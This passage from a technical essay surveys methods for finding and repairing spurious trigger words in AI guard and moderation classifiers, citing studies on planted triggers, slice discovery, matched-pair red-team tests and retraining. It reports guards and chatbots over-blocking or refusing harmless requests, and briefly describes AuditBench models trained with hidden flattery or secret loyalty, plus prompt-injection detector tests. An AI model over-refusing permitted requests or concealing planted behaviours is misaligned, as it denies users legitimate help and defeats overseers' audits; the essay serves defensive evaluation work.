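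Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor to 54% with the "bad" one, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "good" one. When names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor. Accuracy dropped by 4 points even when a name was in just 0.1% of the reviews and a fifth of those had the opposite label.

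The team then checked whether attribution scores could distinguish the planted name from a random one. LIME and the team's own method, which traces the verdict through the most influential attention heads, did this better than integrated gradients. This task is easier than finding a trigger because the researchers had already narrowed the search to names. The team's method can also mislead when a model uses context, since the information may collect at the final full stop, which then gets a high score.

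### Cues that nobody suspects

Planting can also show whether a tool helps someone who doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained some models on X-rays or dog photographs in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background accompanied one class, and others on images without the cue. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to images switched more than 85% of predictions for other classes to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

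Attribution maps usually highlighted a visible tag when the model relied on it, but they often highlighted the tag even when the model did not rely on it. The team compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. On dog photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.79 for models that relied on the tag and 0.77 for normal ones. The gap was wider on hand X-rays (0.67 and 0.46). None of the attribution methods reliably exposed the blur.

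If attribution behaves this way on text, a high score for "kill" may reflect the method's tendency to highlight striking words rather than how much the guard uses the word. One way to check is to train a second guard the same way but without the planted trigger. If the tool gives the trigger word a high score for both guards, the score is not evidence that the first guard relies on it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median answers for the models that relied on a cue.

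| Help provided | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 3 | 2 |

A concept test measures how much a model depends on a feature that the user names, such as stripes. Only participants who had both these tests and a warning rejected the defective models. The paper calls the explanations ineffective without a warning. That is slightly harsh, since people who saw attribution maps rated the defective model 3, a point below the normal one, but a 3 wouldn't stop a deployment. People who saw influential training images gave both normal and defective models a 3, so those images didn't help them tell the two apart.

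*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task and argues, more optimistically, that some may be able to reveal unknown cues.

Someone investigating over-blocking is also better off than a person who sees only images without the cue, a case that Adebayo and colleagues tested separately. The investigator starts from false alarms, and a false alarm caused by a word contains that word. The investigator still has to notice the word, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues' small study found that people aren't especially good at that even with help.

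### Planted blind spots

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested slice discovery methods on models where they knew every failure slice. They generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained models to detect whether a picture contained a square. To create a blind spot, they mislabelled every training picture that had a particular combination of features, such as a square and a circle. The trained models were 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

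They repeated this for 100 models with one to three blind spots each. Each tool could return up to ten groups. A group counted as genuine if at least 80% of its pictures came from one blind spot. A blind spot counted as found if the tool's genuine groups covered at least 80% of it. The team then ran a similar test on real photographs and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Tool | Blind spots found, drawn shapes | False groups, drawn shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
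|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Every tool did much worse on photographs, despite the easier thresholds. Domino and Spotlight also swapped places in the ranking, so testing on artificial data can lead to choosing the wrong tool. The best performer was the team's own tool, PlaneSpot, which reduces the model's internal representations to two dimensions and then clusters them.

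The low false-discovery rates make the tools look better than they are, because the rates exclude models for which a tool found nothing and cover only the top of each tool's list. The team also tuned the tools on 20 models whose blind spots they knew, which someone with a real model can't do. They couldn't calculate a false-discovery rate for photographs, because the models probably had natural blind spots besides the planted ones.

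All the tools found a smaller share of the blind spots when a model had more of them, often because the tools merged several blind spots into one group. A guard with dozens of triggers would therefore be a much harder case than most benchmarks, which plant only one slice per model.

The investigator also has to check that planting worked. In the tests with photographs, the models learned all the intended blind spots in only 65 of 90 attempts, and they were less likely to learn narrow ones, such as elephants with people, than broad ones, such as zebras. Leaving out the failed attempts was necessary, but it favoured tools that are good at finding broad slices.

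### What people conclude from a slice

A good group of errors is of little use if people misread it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students who had some machine learning experience. The model detected objects in photographs, and all its errors were natural rather than planted.

They ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photographs of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, and kept 20 groups from each tool. As a baseline, they made 20 more groups by picking the model's errors at random. Each student saw the top 20 photographs from each of 12 groups, without knowing where the groups came from. For each group, the student described the kind of photograph on which the model did badly. Three students described each group, which gave 180 hypotheses.

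To check a hypothesis, the researchers looked for new photographs that fitted its description. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than on comparison photographs of the same object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the hypotheses.

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | False hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the student's description |
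|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 65% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 51% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 27% | 12.9 of 20 |

Domino clearly beat the baseline. PlaneSpot's lead could be due to chance, although PlaneSpot had done best in the tests with planted blind spots. Across all three conditions, 49% of the hypotheses were false. Some of these may describe a real but smaller weakness, since a hypothesis about a group with a 15-point gap counted as false. Domino kept its lead when the researchers varied the cut-off.

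The students found the tools' groups easier to describe than random errors, but descriptions that fitted most of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on the two tools.

This happens because the tools look for errors. Suppose a guard flags 10% of harmless prompts about kitchen knives, only slightly more than it flags on other topics. A tool might still return a group of 20 knife prompts, 18 of them flagged, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the guard fails on knives. If someone ran a fresh sample of harmless knife prompts through the guard, it would flag only about 10% of them.

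The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the tools' groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. It therefore makes sense to have several people describe a group separately and test each description.

Checking the hypotheses was the weakest part of the study. For each one, the researchers examined at most 40 matching photographs, which they found with an image-search model. The search favoured clear views, so the detector was right on 88% of the retrieved broccoli photographs but only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The researchers therefore drew the comparison sample from the same kind of search. The 136 hypotheses also came from only 15 people and 60 groups, so they aren't fully independent.

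A hypothesis about a word is much easier to check, because the investigator can calculate the flag rate across all labelled prompts that contain the word.

### Natural triggers are harder to find

Most planted triggers predict the label perfectly, so they are easy to learn and easy to spot. Counting the labels each word appears with would find such a trigger almost immediately, whether or not the guard had learned it. The markers in Bastings and colleagues' study were also new words with no meaning. A natural trigger such as "kill" is real evidence of harm in some sentences, shares its effect with words like "attack", and may matter only in certain contexts.

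Natural failures also overlap, so it isn't clear how to count them. *HiBug2* (2025), which looks for slices in image models, reports that repairing one slice also improved accuracy on slices that shared some of its features. It concludes that separate slices aren't necessarily separate bugs, and says the field has no standard way to evaluate these tools.

Safe examples that resemble unsafe ones can also mislead data attribution methods. *DATE-LM* tested whether these methods could pick out unsafe training examples. They did well until the test included safety-aligned examples, many of which they mistook for unsafe ones. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were largely unaffected. A planted-trigger test without such distractors would overstate how well influence methods work.

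A tool's success can depend on how researchers planted the hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 chat models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and had an AI agent look for them. The best tool, which tried many text openings on the model, raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and the tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations.

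*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked at behaviours that nobody had planted. One chat model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, apparently because the function's parameters were called "max" and "min". After the team renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30.

The team then asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a behaviour, with or without tools that read the model's activations. Similar tools had helped expose planted behaviours, but they didn't help here. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept absent from the prompt, while an ordinary part of the prompt usually causes a natural one. A guard's trigger is an ordinary part of the prompt too, but these tools differ from the ones that score words or group errors, and anyone who can query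 a guard can make the edit instead of predicting its effect.

Nobody appears to have published a planted-trigger test of discovery tools on a current guard model. WildGuard would be a good place to start because its training data is public. A realistic test would plant several ordinary words at once, label perhaps 80% of the texts containing each word "harmful", and make some words act as triggers only when next to another word. Even then, the measured recall would apply only to triggers like the planted ones.

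### Evidence without an answer key

For a guard that nobody has retrained, random words are a useful control. Suppose 30 of a tool's 50 words pass a counterfactual edit test, and so do 3 of 50 random words that are about equally common. If 6% of harmless words pass by luck and every real trigger passes, about 29 of the tool's words are real triggers, a precision of about 57%. Another check is to run the test on a task where it should find nothing, such as the film reviews that Ravuru and Srivastava used.

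Shuffling does a similar job for error rates. In Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, the researchers start with a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a text is long, and compare the model's error rates with and without each one. They then create decoys by randomly reassigning a property's yes and no answers among the texts. If L real properties and K decoys enter the test, and R real ones and D decoys show a gap of at least τ, the estimated share of false finds is

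(L / K) × D / R.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate words and 20 of 5,000 decoys have a gap of 20 points or more. The decoy rate is 0.4%, so chance alone should produce about 4 of the 50 words, or 8%. Properties that pass must also show a gap of at least 10 points, in the same direction, on texts set aside earlier, because the words at the top of any list are there partly through luck.

The method isn't clearly better than older statistical methods. On shuffled data with no real patterns, it reported at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for the Benjamini–Hochberg correction followed by the same check. With 115 to 160 examples in total, it confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and the gap had to be 36 to 47 points for it to succeed about 80% of the time. Finding nothing in a small test set is therefore weak evidence that a guard has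 no triggers.

The overlap between two tools' findings can give a rough estimate of recall. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. The same calculation works for trigger words. If one tool finds 30 confirmed triggers, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. Together the tools have found 38, so about 12 are still missing.

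This assumes that the tools find triggers independently. In practice, both probably find the common, strong ones first, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Some tools barely differ. In Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as the gradient times the embedding, so agreement between them would be uninformative.

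Repeated runs help to weed out words that a tool lists by accident. The runs should use different kinds of text as well as different random samples, because a ranking can be stable on one kind of text and change completely on another, as Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita found when they scanned a chat model's vocabulary. A word that keeps appearing may still be a result of the method itself, and running a second, unrelated tool on the same texts tests for that better than rerunning the first.

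## Turning candidate triggers into red-team tests

Suspect words are only guesses, whichever tool produces them, so the next step is to turn each one into a claim that a test could prove wrong. An example is "At a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags harmless programming questions containing 'kill' at least 10 percentage points more often than the same questions with 'close'." This claim specifies the word and its sense, the kind of text, the guard's setting and the smallest effect worth acting on, whereas "The guard has a problem with 'kill'" is too vague to test. Investigators should write the claim down before they run the test, so that they can't adjust it to fit the results.

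### Collecting every text that fits

The investigator then gathers all the texts that fit the hypothesis, including the ones the guard got right. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* that slice discovery tends to omit these correct cases. This omission helps explain why about half of the testable hypotheses in Johnson and colleagues' study were false.

A text search for a word and its other forms, such as "kill" and "killing", finds every text that uses the word, but it can miss most of the texts about a topic. When Yang and colleagues looked for comments about a hotel's location, searching for "location" found 6% of them. A longer pattern with words such as "walk" and "near" found 65%, but they wrote it only after reading nearly a third of the comments they were looking for.

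Their tool, SemSlicer, uses language models instead. The user supplies a dataset and a criterion, such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns the criterion into a yes/no question about each text. In the best automatic version, GPT-4 answers the question for eight sample texts, and a smaller model uses those answers as examples to label the whole dataset. A person can also edit the question. Yang and colleagues estimate that a slice of 6,000 comments costs between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with $432 for crowdworkers.

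On 26 slices with known members, SemSlicer's average F1 score was 71.6% without human help and 75.9% with it. A classifier was significantly less accurate on seven of the slices than on the dataset as a whole. SemSlicer's versions of the slices revealed all seven and produced one false alarm.

The imperfect slices still made some problems look smaller than they were. A toxicity classifier was 82.8% accurate on comments about homosexuality, compared with 93.5% on all comments. On SemSlicer's version of that slice, it was 87.8% accurate, so the gap shrank from 10.7 points to 5.7. Errors in the reference labels may explain part of this difference. Yang and colleagues checked 40 items that those labels marked as wrongly included in four slices, and judged that 24 belonged.

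For a trigger word, it makes sense to combine text search with a language model. The search finds every message containing "kill", and the model picks out those in which the word means closing a program. The question given to the model has to be specific. A researcher who tried SemSlicer with the criterion "gender" got many texts that merely contained gendered pronouns, and had to change the criterion to "power imbalance".

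### Matched pairs and controls

Even a complete group only allows comparisons between different texts, so the investigator also needs matched pairs of a text and its counterfactual edit.

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) shows that a trigger's association with errors in a dataset can be much larger than the effect of changing the trigger. The study tested language models that approve or block the actions of AI agents. In one dataset, tags named "INFORMATION" surround text that an attacker may have planted. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.5% of safe actions when the tags were present and 0.4% when they weren't, a gap of 74 points. But when the researchers renamed the tags in 32 safe cases, its blocking rate fell by only 17 points. GPT-5.6 Luna had a 10-point gap in the original data, and renaming the tags didn't change its average blocking rate.

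Other differences between the cases probably explain much of Haiku's gap. But the new tag name still described the text as untrusted and external, so it may have kept some of the old name's effect.

Several details of this experiment are worth copying. Demirkiran and Ernstberger fixed the cases and edits before running the edited versions, so they couldn't select the ones that worked. They ran each version three times in mixed order, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. They also included a placebo edit that changed only the spacing, which lowered blocking of safe actions by 3 points. Replacing the names of the agent's tools with meaningless codes raised blocking of safe actions by 23 points, so unfamiliar wording alone can make a guard block more of them.

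A random-word control serves as the placebo for a trigger word. The main edit changes "How do I kill a frozen program?" to "How do I close a frozen program?", and the control changes "frozen" to "stuck". If both edits flip the verdict equally often, the guard is sensitive to small changes in general rather than to "kill" specifically.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with matched pairs in 2024. They used 34 word pairs to swap words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority in about 26,000 template sentences and 9,000 sentences from real posts. A group's average could hide a strong trigger. "Gay" raised the services' scores by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Google's service also had trouble with texts about Muslims, but swapping the identity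 words didn't have the large effect they expected. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may be responsible, which they could test with more pairs.

People who haven't seen the guard's verdict also need to confirm that each edited text still has the right label. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that they did no such check. The test also needs varied harmless uses of the trigger word. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists nine legitimate angles on a harmful topic, including legal, historical, journalistic and clinical ones. None covers figurative uses such as killing a program, so the test would have to add those.

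### How many texts a test needs

Suppose a guard flags 15% of harmless texts with the word and 5% of those without it. The investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of texts needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false-positive rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error risk and detection rate. Here this gives

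7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.0475) / 0.01 ≈ 138.

Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious, needs about 160 texts per group. Detecting smaller differences takes more texts, about 1,060 per group to tell 8% from 5%. Testing more words also raises the number. With 20 words and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false-positive risk among them, each comparison of 15% with 5% needs about 262 texts per group.

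If the word occurs in one harmless message in 1,000, a random sample needs about 138,000 harmless messages to include 138 with the word, which is too many to label by hand. If the operator has a log that large, a text search can find the messages that contain the word, and people need to label only those. Otherwise someone has to collect texts from places where the word is common, or generate them.

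Matched pairs need fewer texts, because the two versions share everything else that affects the verdict. Suppose the word turns a pass into a flag in 10% of pairs and never does the opposite. Six flips are then enough for significance, because if the word had no effect, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. With 78 pairs, there is an 80% chance of at least six flips. If some flips went the other way, the test would need more pairs.

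Many published comparisons are smaller than this. Lek and colleagues tested guards on three sets of 113 harmless prompts, with one attack-like word per prompt in the first set, two in the second and three in the third. Granite Guardian flagged 2 prompts in the first set and 12 in the third, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. WildGuard's count rose from 1 to 3 and Qwen3Guard's from 0 to 4, but neither increase is statistically significant, so both could be noise.

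### Suites of functional tests

A functional test checks one specific ability, such as recognising that a sentence condemns a slur instead of using it. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built 29 such tests for hate speech classifiers, containing 3,728 short texts. They chose the abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eleven of the tests contain non-hateful texts that each differ minimally from a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants", whose counterpart says the opposite.

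Five trained annotators labelled every text. When fewer than four agreed with the intended label, Röttger and colleagues removed the text and all others made from the same template. They removed 173 texts in total. Removing whole templates kept the number of texts for each protected group balanced.

The table gives the share of texts that two commercial models classified correctly in late 2020 and early 2021.

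| Test | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements that name a group | 84.1% | 100% |
| Positive statements that name a group | 54.0% | 100% |
| Hateful statements made harmless by negation | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| All non-hateful texts | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| All hateful texts | 89.5% | 9.0% |

Perspective had little trouble with neutral mentions of a group but failed when a harmless sentence contained a hateful phrase. A list of single words would not have separated these two cases. The scores are old, but Hartmann and colleagues found in 2024 that all five services they tested, including a later version of Perspective, still over-blocked some replies to hate speech.

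A suite can also break down errors by word. In the test on reclaimed slurs, one of Röttger and colleagues' own models classified every text with one slur correctly and every text with three others incorrectly. But each slur had only 15 to 19 texts, so smaller differences would mean little.

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness, not that it performs well in general. Tests also don't always carry over to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

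Newer suites start from known triggers. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write harmless prompts around words known to set off prompt-injection detectors. Each prompt begins with an ordinary question for a particular application, such as a travel or shopping assistant. GPT-4o then adds a linking phrase with a trigger word and a second harmless request. *CAPTURE* excludes content moderation guards such as WildGuard, but the same method would work on these guards.

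The same detector could behave very differently across applications. ProtectAI's detector flagged 27% of the harmless prompts for a Python assistant and 82% of those for a travel assistant. An operator should therefore generate tests for its own application.

The results are weaker evidence about the words themselves, because CAPTURE has no matched versions of its prompts without them. Some of the linking phrases are also odd ("once that's obeyed"), and a detector might react to those phrases instead of the words being tested. People agreed with only about 90% of GPT-4o's labels. If 10% of the "harmless" prompts deserved a flag, even a perfect detector would appear to over-block 10% of the time.

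Two results suggest an error in the experiment. In five of the six applications, InjecGuard flagged at least 98% of harmless prompts and missed at least 98% of attacks. FMOPS flagged nothing, although Li and colleagues found that it flagged 65% of ordinary harmless prompts. Swapping these detectors' output labels would produce both patterns. Testing each detector first on a few texts with obvious answers is a quick way to catch such mistakes.

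### Extending a failure with a language model

A fixed test suite checks only for failures its designers thought of. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presents AdaTest, in which a person and a language model search for more failures together. The person starts with a few tests on one topic. GPT-3 writes dozens of similar ones, and AdaTest runs them through the model under test and ranks them by how badly that model does. The person reads only the top few and keeps the valid ones, which become examples for the next round.

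Several rounds of suggestions can turn a passing test into a failing one. A sentiment classifier correctly gave "This is not good" no chance of being positive. After several rounds, a user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier rated 94% likely to be positive.

In one experiment, 24 people without a technical background looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective would label toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote every statement themselves. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may have helped, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for at most a factor of 2.5.

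Half of the participants were progressive and half were conservative, and each wrote statements for both sides. Other people confirmed that the statements were acceptable twice as often when participants wrote for their own side. Tests of words that affect a particular group should therefore involve members of that group. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later extension that adds reusable prompts based on experts' auditing strategies.

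More recent tools automate most of the search. *ORFuzz* (Zhang and Wang, 2025) and *EVOREFUSE* (2025) use evolutionary methods, which repeatedly change prompts and keep the promising ones, to find harmless requests that chatbots refuse. Neither tests guard models, which should be easier targets because their scores show whether each change brings a harmless text closer to being flagged.

The resulting texts are good examples of failure but a poor basis for estimating how often models fail. About 7% of the tests that ORFuzz generated were valid cases of over-refusal. Zhang and Wang then assembled 1,855 cases that trigger over-refusal in many models. Ten chatbots refused 64% of these on average, a high rate that reflects how the cases were chosen. To measure a guard's false-positive rate, an investigator needs a fresh set of texts chosen without regard to any model's verdicts.

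Automatic changes can also make it hard to tell what caused a failure. One instruction tested in *EVOREFUSE* asks a model to add "a large number of sensitive phrases and words" while keeping the request harmless. If the guard flags the result, it isn't clear which word was responsible, and someone has to check that the request is still harmless.

### Testing both kinds of error

A test of a candidate trigger word needs harmless texts that contain the word, to measure over-blocking. It also needs harmful texts without the word, because a guard that relies on it may miss harm when it is absent.

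In Hartmann and colleagues' tests, Perspective flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech, and 3.3% of those in Civil Comments, where the hate is more explicit. But it missed 75% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, compared with 21% in Civil Comments.

The safest way to build the harmful half is to select texts from an existing labelled collection with controlled access, so nobody has to write new ones. Within each category of harm, the investigator compares the miss rates for texts with and without the word. A large difference suggests that the model relies on the word but doesn't prove it, because the texts aren't matched pairs.

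The two halves should have separate scores. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) scores a chatbot's refusals this way, using 1,539 held-out prompts it should refuse and 1,539 similar ones it should answer.

### Deciding which triggers matter most

A word's effect on traffic depends on how often it occurs and how strongly the guard reacts to it. The number of extra false alarms is the number of harmless messages containing the word multiplied by the increase in their flag rate. The figures below are invented.

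| Trigger | Harmless messages with it, per million | Increase in flag rate | Extra false alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" in programming questions | 1,000 | 10 points | 100 |
| "gay" in neutral statements | 500 | 15 points | 75 |
| "overdose" in requests for help | 50 | 60 points | 30 |

"Kill" causes the most false alarms, but a programmer can usually rephrase the question. False alarms on "gay" mostly affect one group of people, and those on "overdose" could delay urgent help. I would fix "overdose" first, but the operator has to judge how much each kind of harm matters.

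Test suites are full of difficult cases, so they can't show how many users a trigger affects. Frequencies should come from the guard's own traffic. The guard versions in *PGuard* (2026) flagged between 6% and 15% of harmless prompts in two over-refusal suites, on average, but only 4% to 5% of harmless text queries from real traffic.

### Tests to keep out of training

Failed tests make useful training examples, but as Ribeiro and Lundberg note, a test that goes into the training data no longer works as a test. The investigator should set some failed tests aside before retraining.

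Splitting the texts at random isn't enough, because near-copies will end up in both the training and test sets. Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table that memorised the usual label for each software tool an agent used. It had an F1 score of 0.90 when the training and test data covered the same application areas, and 0.50 when the test area was new. Tests of trigger words therefore need to hold out whole templates and sources, and some words entirely.

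CAPTURE shows why the held-out tests should include texts from another source. Kholkar and Ahuja trained a detector partly on prompts they generated. It flagged at most 2% of the harmless test prompts from the same generator, but 21% of those in NotInject, the older set from which they took the trigger words.

Held-out tests also go out of date. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends adding new prompts periodically because models and the ways people use them change. Some suites are becoming too easy to show differences between the best guards. For example, the latest guard from Islam and colleagues has little room left to improve on XSTest.

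### Who should see the list

A list of triggers for a guard in use also describes its weaknesses. Words that make the guard miss harmful text are the most sensitive part, but even over-blocked words show which wording it depends on. The operator should give the full list and the harmful test texts only to people who need them for testing and repair, and should record who has access.

Outsiders still need enough information to check the operator's claims. The operator can publish false-positive and miss rates, the test design and most of the harmless examples without revealing which words cause misses. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) similarly releases its benchmark but withholds the exact prompt its guard uses in production, partly for security reasons.

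Keeping the list of triggers secret protects a guard model much less when its weights are public, because anyone can run the same discovery tools on it. For such a model, fixing the failures quickly matters more than hiding the list.

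## Retraining the guard and checking the repair

Once red-team tests have confirmed a trigger, the best repair depends on why the guard learned it. If the training labels are wrong, the developer should correct them. If the labels are right but the data contain few harmless uses of the trigger word, the developer can add more or give the existing ones more weight. Any of these changes can make the guard worse on other texts, so the developer also needs to test the retrained model.

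### Changing the training data

Fixing label errors comes first, because every other repair depends on the labels. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a regular check used by OpenAI's moderation team. The team splits the training set in two, trains a model on each half and uses it to score the other half. When a model's prediction differs from the label, they flag the text. They then read a random portion of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% have wrong labels, annotators relabel all the flagged texts.

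This check can miss the labeling errors that created a trigger. If annotators consistently marked questions about killing a program as harmful, both models would learn the same mistake, and their predictions would match the incorrect labels. The developer should therefore also read the training texts that contain the trigger.

If the labels are right, the usual problem is a shortage of counterexamples. In the earlier example of 10,000 training prompts, 160 of the 200 with "kill" were harmful, compared with half of all prompts. Adding 120 harmless prompts with "kill" would bring the harmful share of prompts with that word down to half. Deleting 120 of the harmful ones would do the same, but it would leave only a quarter as many harmful prompts with the word to train the guard on. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) compares downsampling, upsampling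 and deleting the suspect words, and proposes having a language model write the missing texts instead.

Training on harmless texts that contain "kill" teaches the guard that the word alone doesn't make a text harmful. The training data also needs harmful texts without the word, or the guard may learn to treat the word's absence as a sign of safety. It still needs plenty of real threats that contain "kill".

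### Reweighting groups and retraining the last layer

Sometimes the counterexamples exist but are too rare to affect training much. The developer can then sort the texts into four groups (harmful or harmless, with or without the trigger) and give the neglected groups more weight. Group DRO does this throughout training by putting more weight on whichever groups have the highest loss. It needs a group label for every training text, which is easy to assign when the trigger is a word and harder when it is something like refusal wording. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. It needs group labels only for tuning, but it will also put extra weight on mislabelled texts.

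Deep Feature Reweighting, from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, changes only the model's last layer. It works as follows:

1. Train the classifier in the usual way, or take one that already exists.
2. From labelled texts kept out of training, keep the whole of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group.
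3. Run these texts through the model and record z, the list of numbers that enters the last layer.
4. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to the balanced texts.
5. Repeat with ten different random samples and average the weights.

With two labels, the new layer is a logistic regression. It finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

where y is +1 for a harmful text and −1 for a harmless one. The last term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Its strength λ is the only setting to tune, and the team tuned it on half of the held-out data.

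The method relies on the earlier layers having learned the right features as well as the false ones. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird during training. The model was 38.4% accurate on its worst group when backgrounds and birds didn't match, but 94% accurate when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

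They also tested the method on CivilComments, using BERT and the 16 identity groups described earlier.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 70.1% | 87.2% |

Deep Feature Reweighting has slightly the best worst-group accuracy, but it raised the average error rate from 7.9% to 12.8%. JTT's worst-group accuracy was within a point of that, and its average error rate rose by only one point, so on these figures JTT would be the better choice for most operators. Retraining the last layer is useful mainly because it takes little computation. It can also work with groups that a tool discovered. Ravuru and Srivastava used it this way to raise BERT's worst-group accuracy to 71.8%.

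If the earlier layers have lost the distinction between a threat and a figure of speech, a new last layer can't restore it. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. They retrain on selected features from all the layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

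Many current guards output their verdict as a word, so their last layer scores the whole vocabulary. A developer could instead train a new two-way classifier on that layer's input at the point where the guard would output "safe" or "unsafe".

### Penalising reliance during training

Influence scores can also guide retraining. Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, start from the idea that a trigger shouldn't determine which training examples matter. For a harmful prompt with "kill", other harmful prompts should have about the same influence whether or not they contain "kill". The method therefore samples k harmful prompts with the word (a₁ to aₖ) and k without it (b₁ to bₖ), and penalises the difference in their average influence on the first prompt, x:

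J = [ (1/k) Σᵢ I(aᵢ, x) − (1/k) Σᵢ I(bᵢ, x) ]².

Here I is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two texts. Training alternates between ordinary steps, which improve the verdicts, and steps that reduce J.

Han and Tsvetkov tested this on BERT with two artificial tasks. The first was to tell long sentences from short ones, but a word at the start gave away the answer in 90% of the training sentences. On test sentences where that word was uninformative, average accuracy over five training runs rose from 76.0% to 80.5%, compared with 85.0% for a model that never saw the misleading word. On the second, a grammar task, average accuracy over five runs rose from 75.3% to 88.2%. A simpler version that applies the penalty only at the last layer did about as well, averaging 82.2% and 87.5% on the two tasks.

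Neither task involves moderation. The full version of the method needs second derivatives, which would take a lot of compute for a guard with billions of weights. When the team revealed the misleading cue for only part of the training data, some runs failed to learn even the training set, and the reported averages exclude those runs. The premise is also doubtful for a word like "kill", since a threat that uses the word is more like other threats that use it. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) penalises reliance on biased words more directly, and reports better results on adversarial texts with little harm to ordinary ones. For most triggers, adding data is still easier to try first.

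### InjecGuard, from flagged words to a new detector

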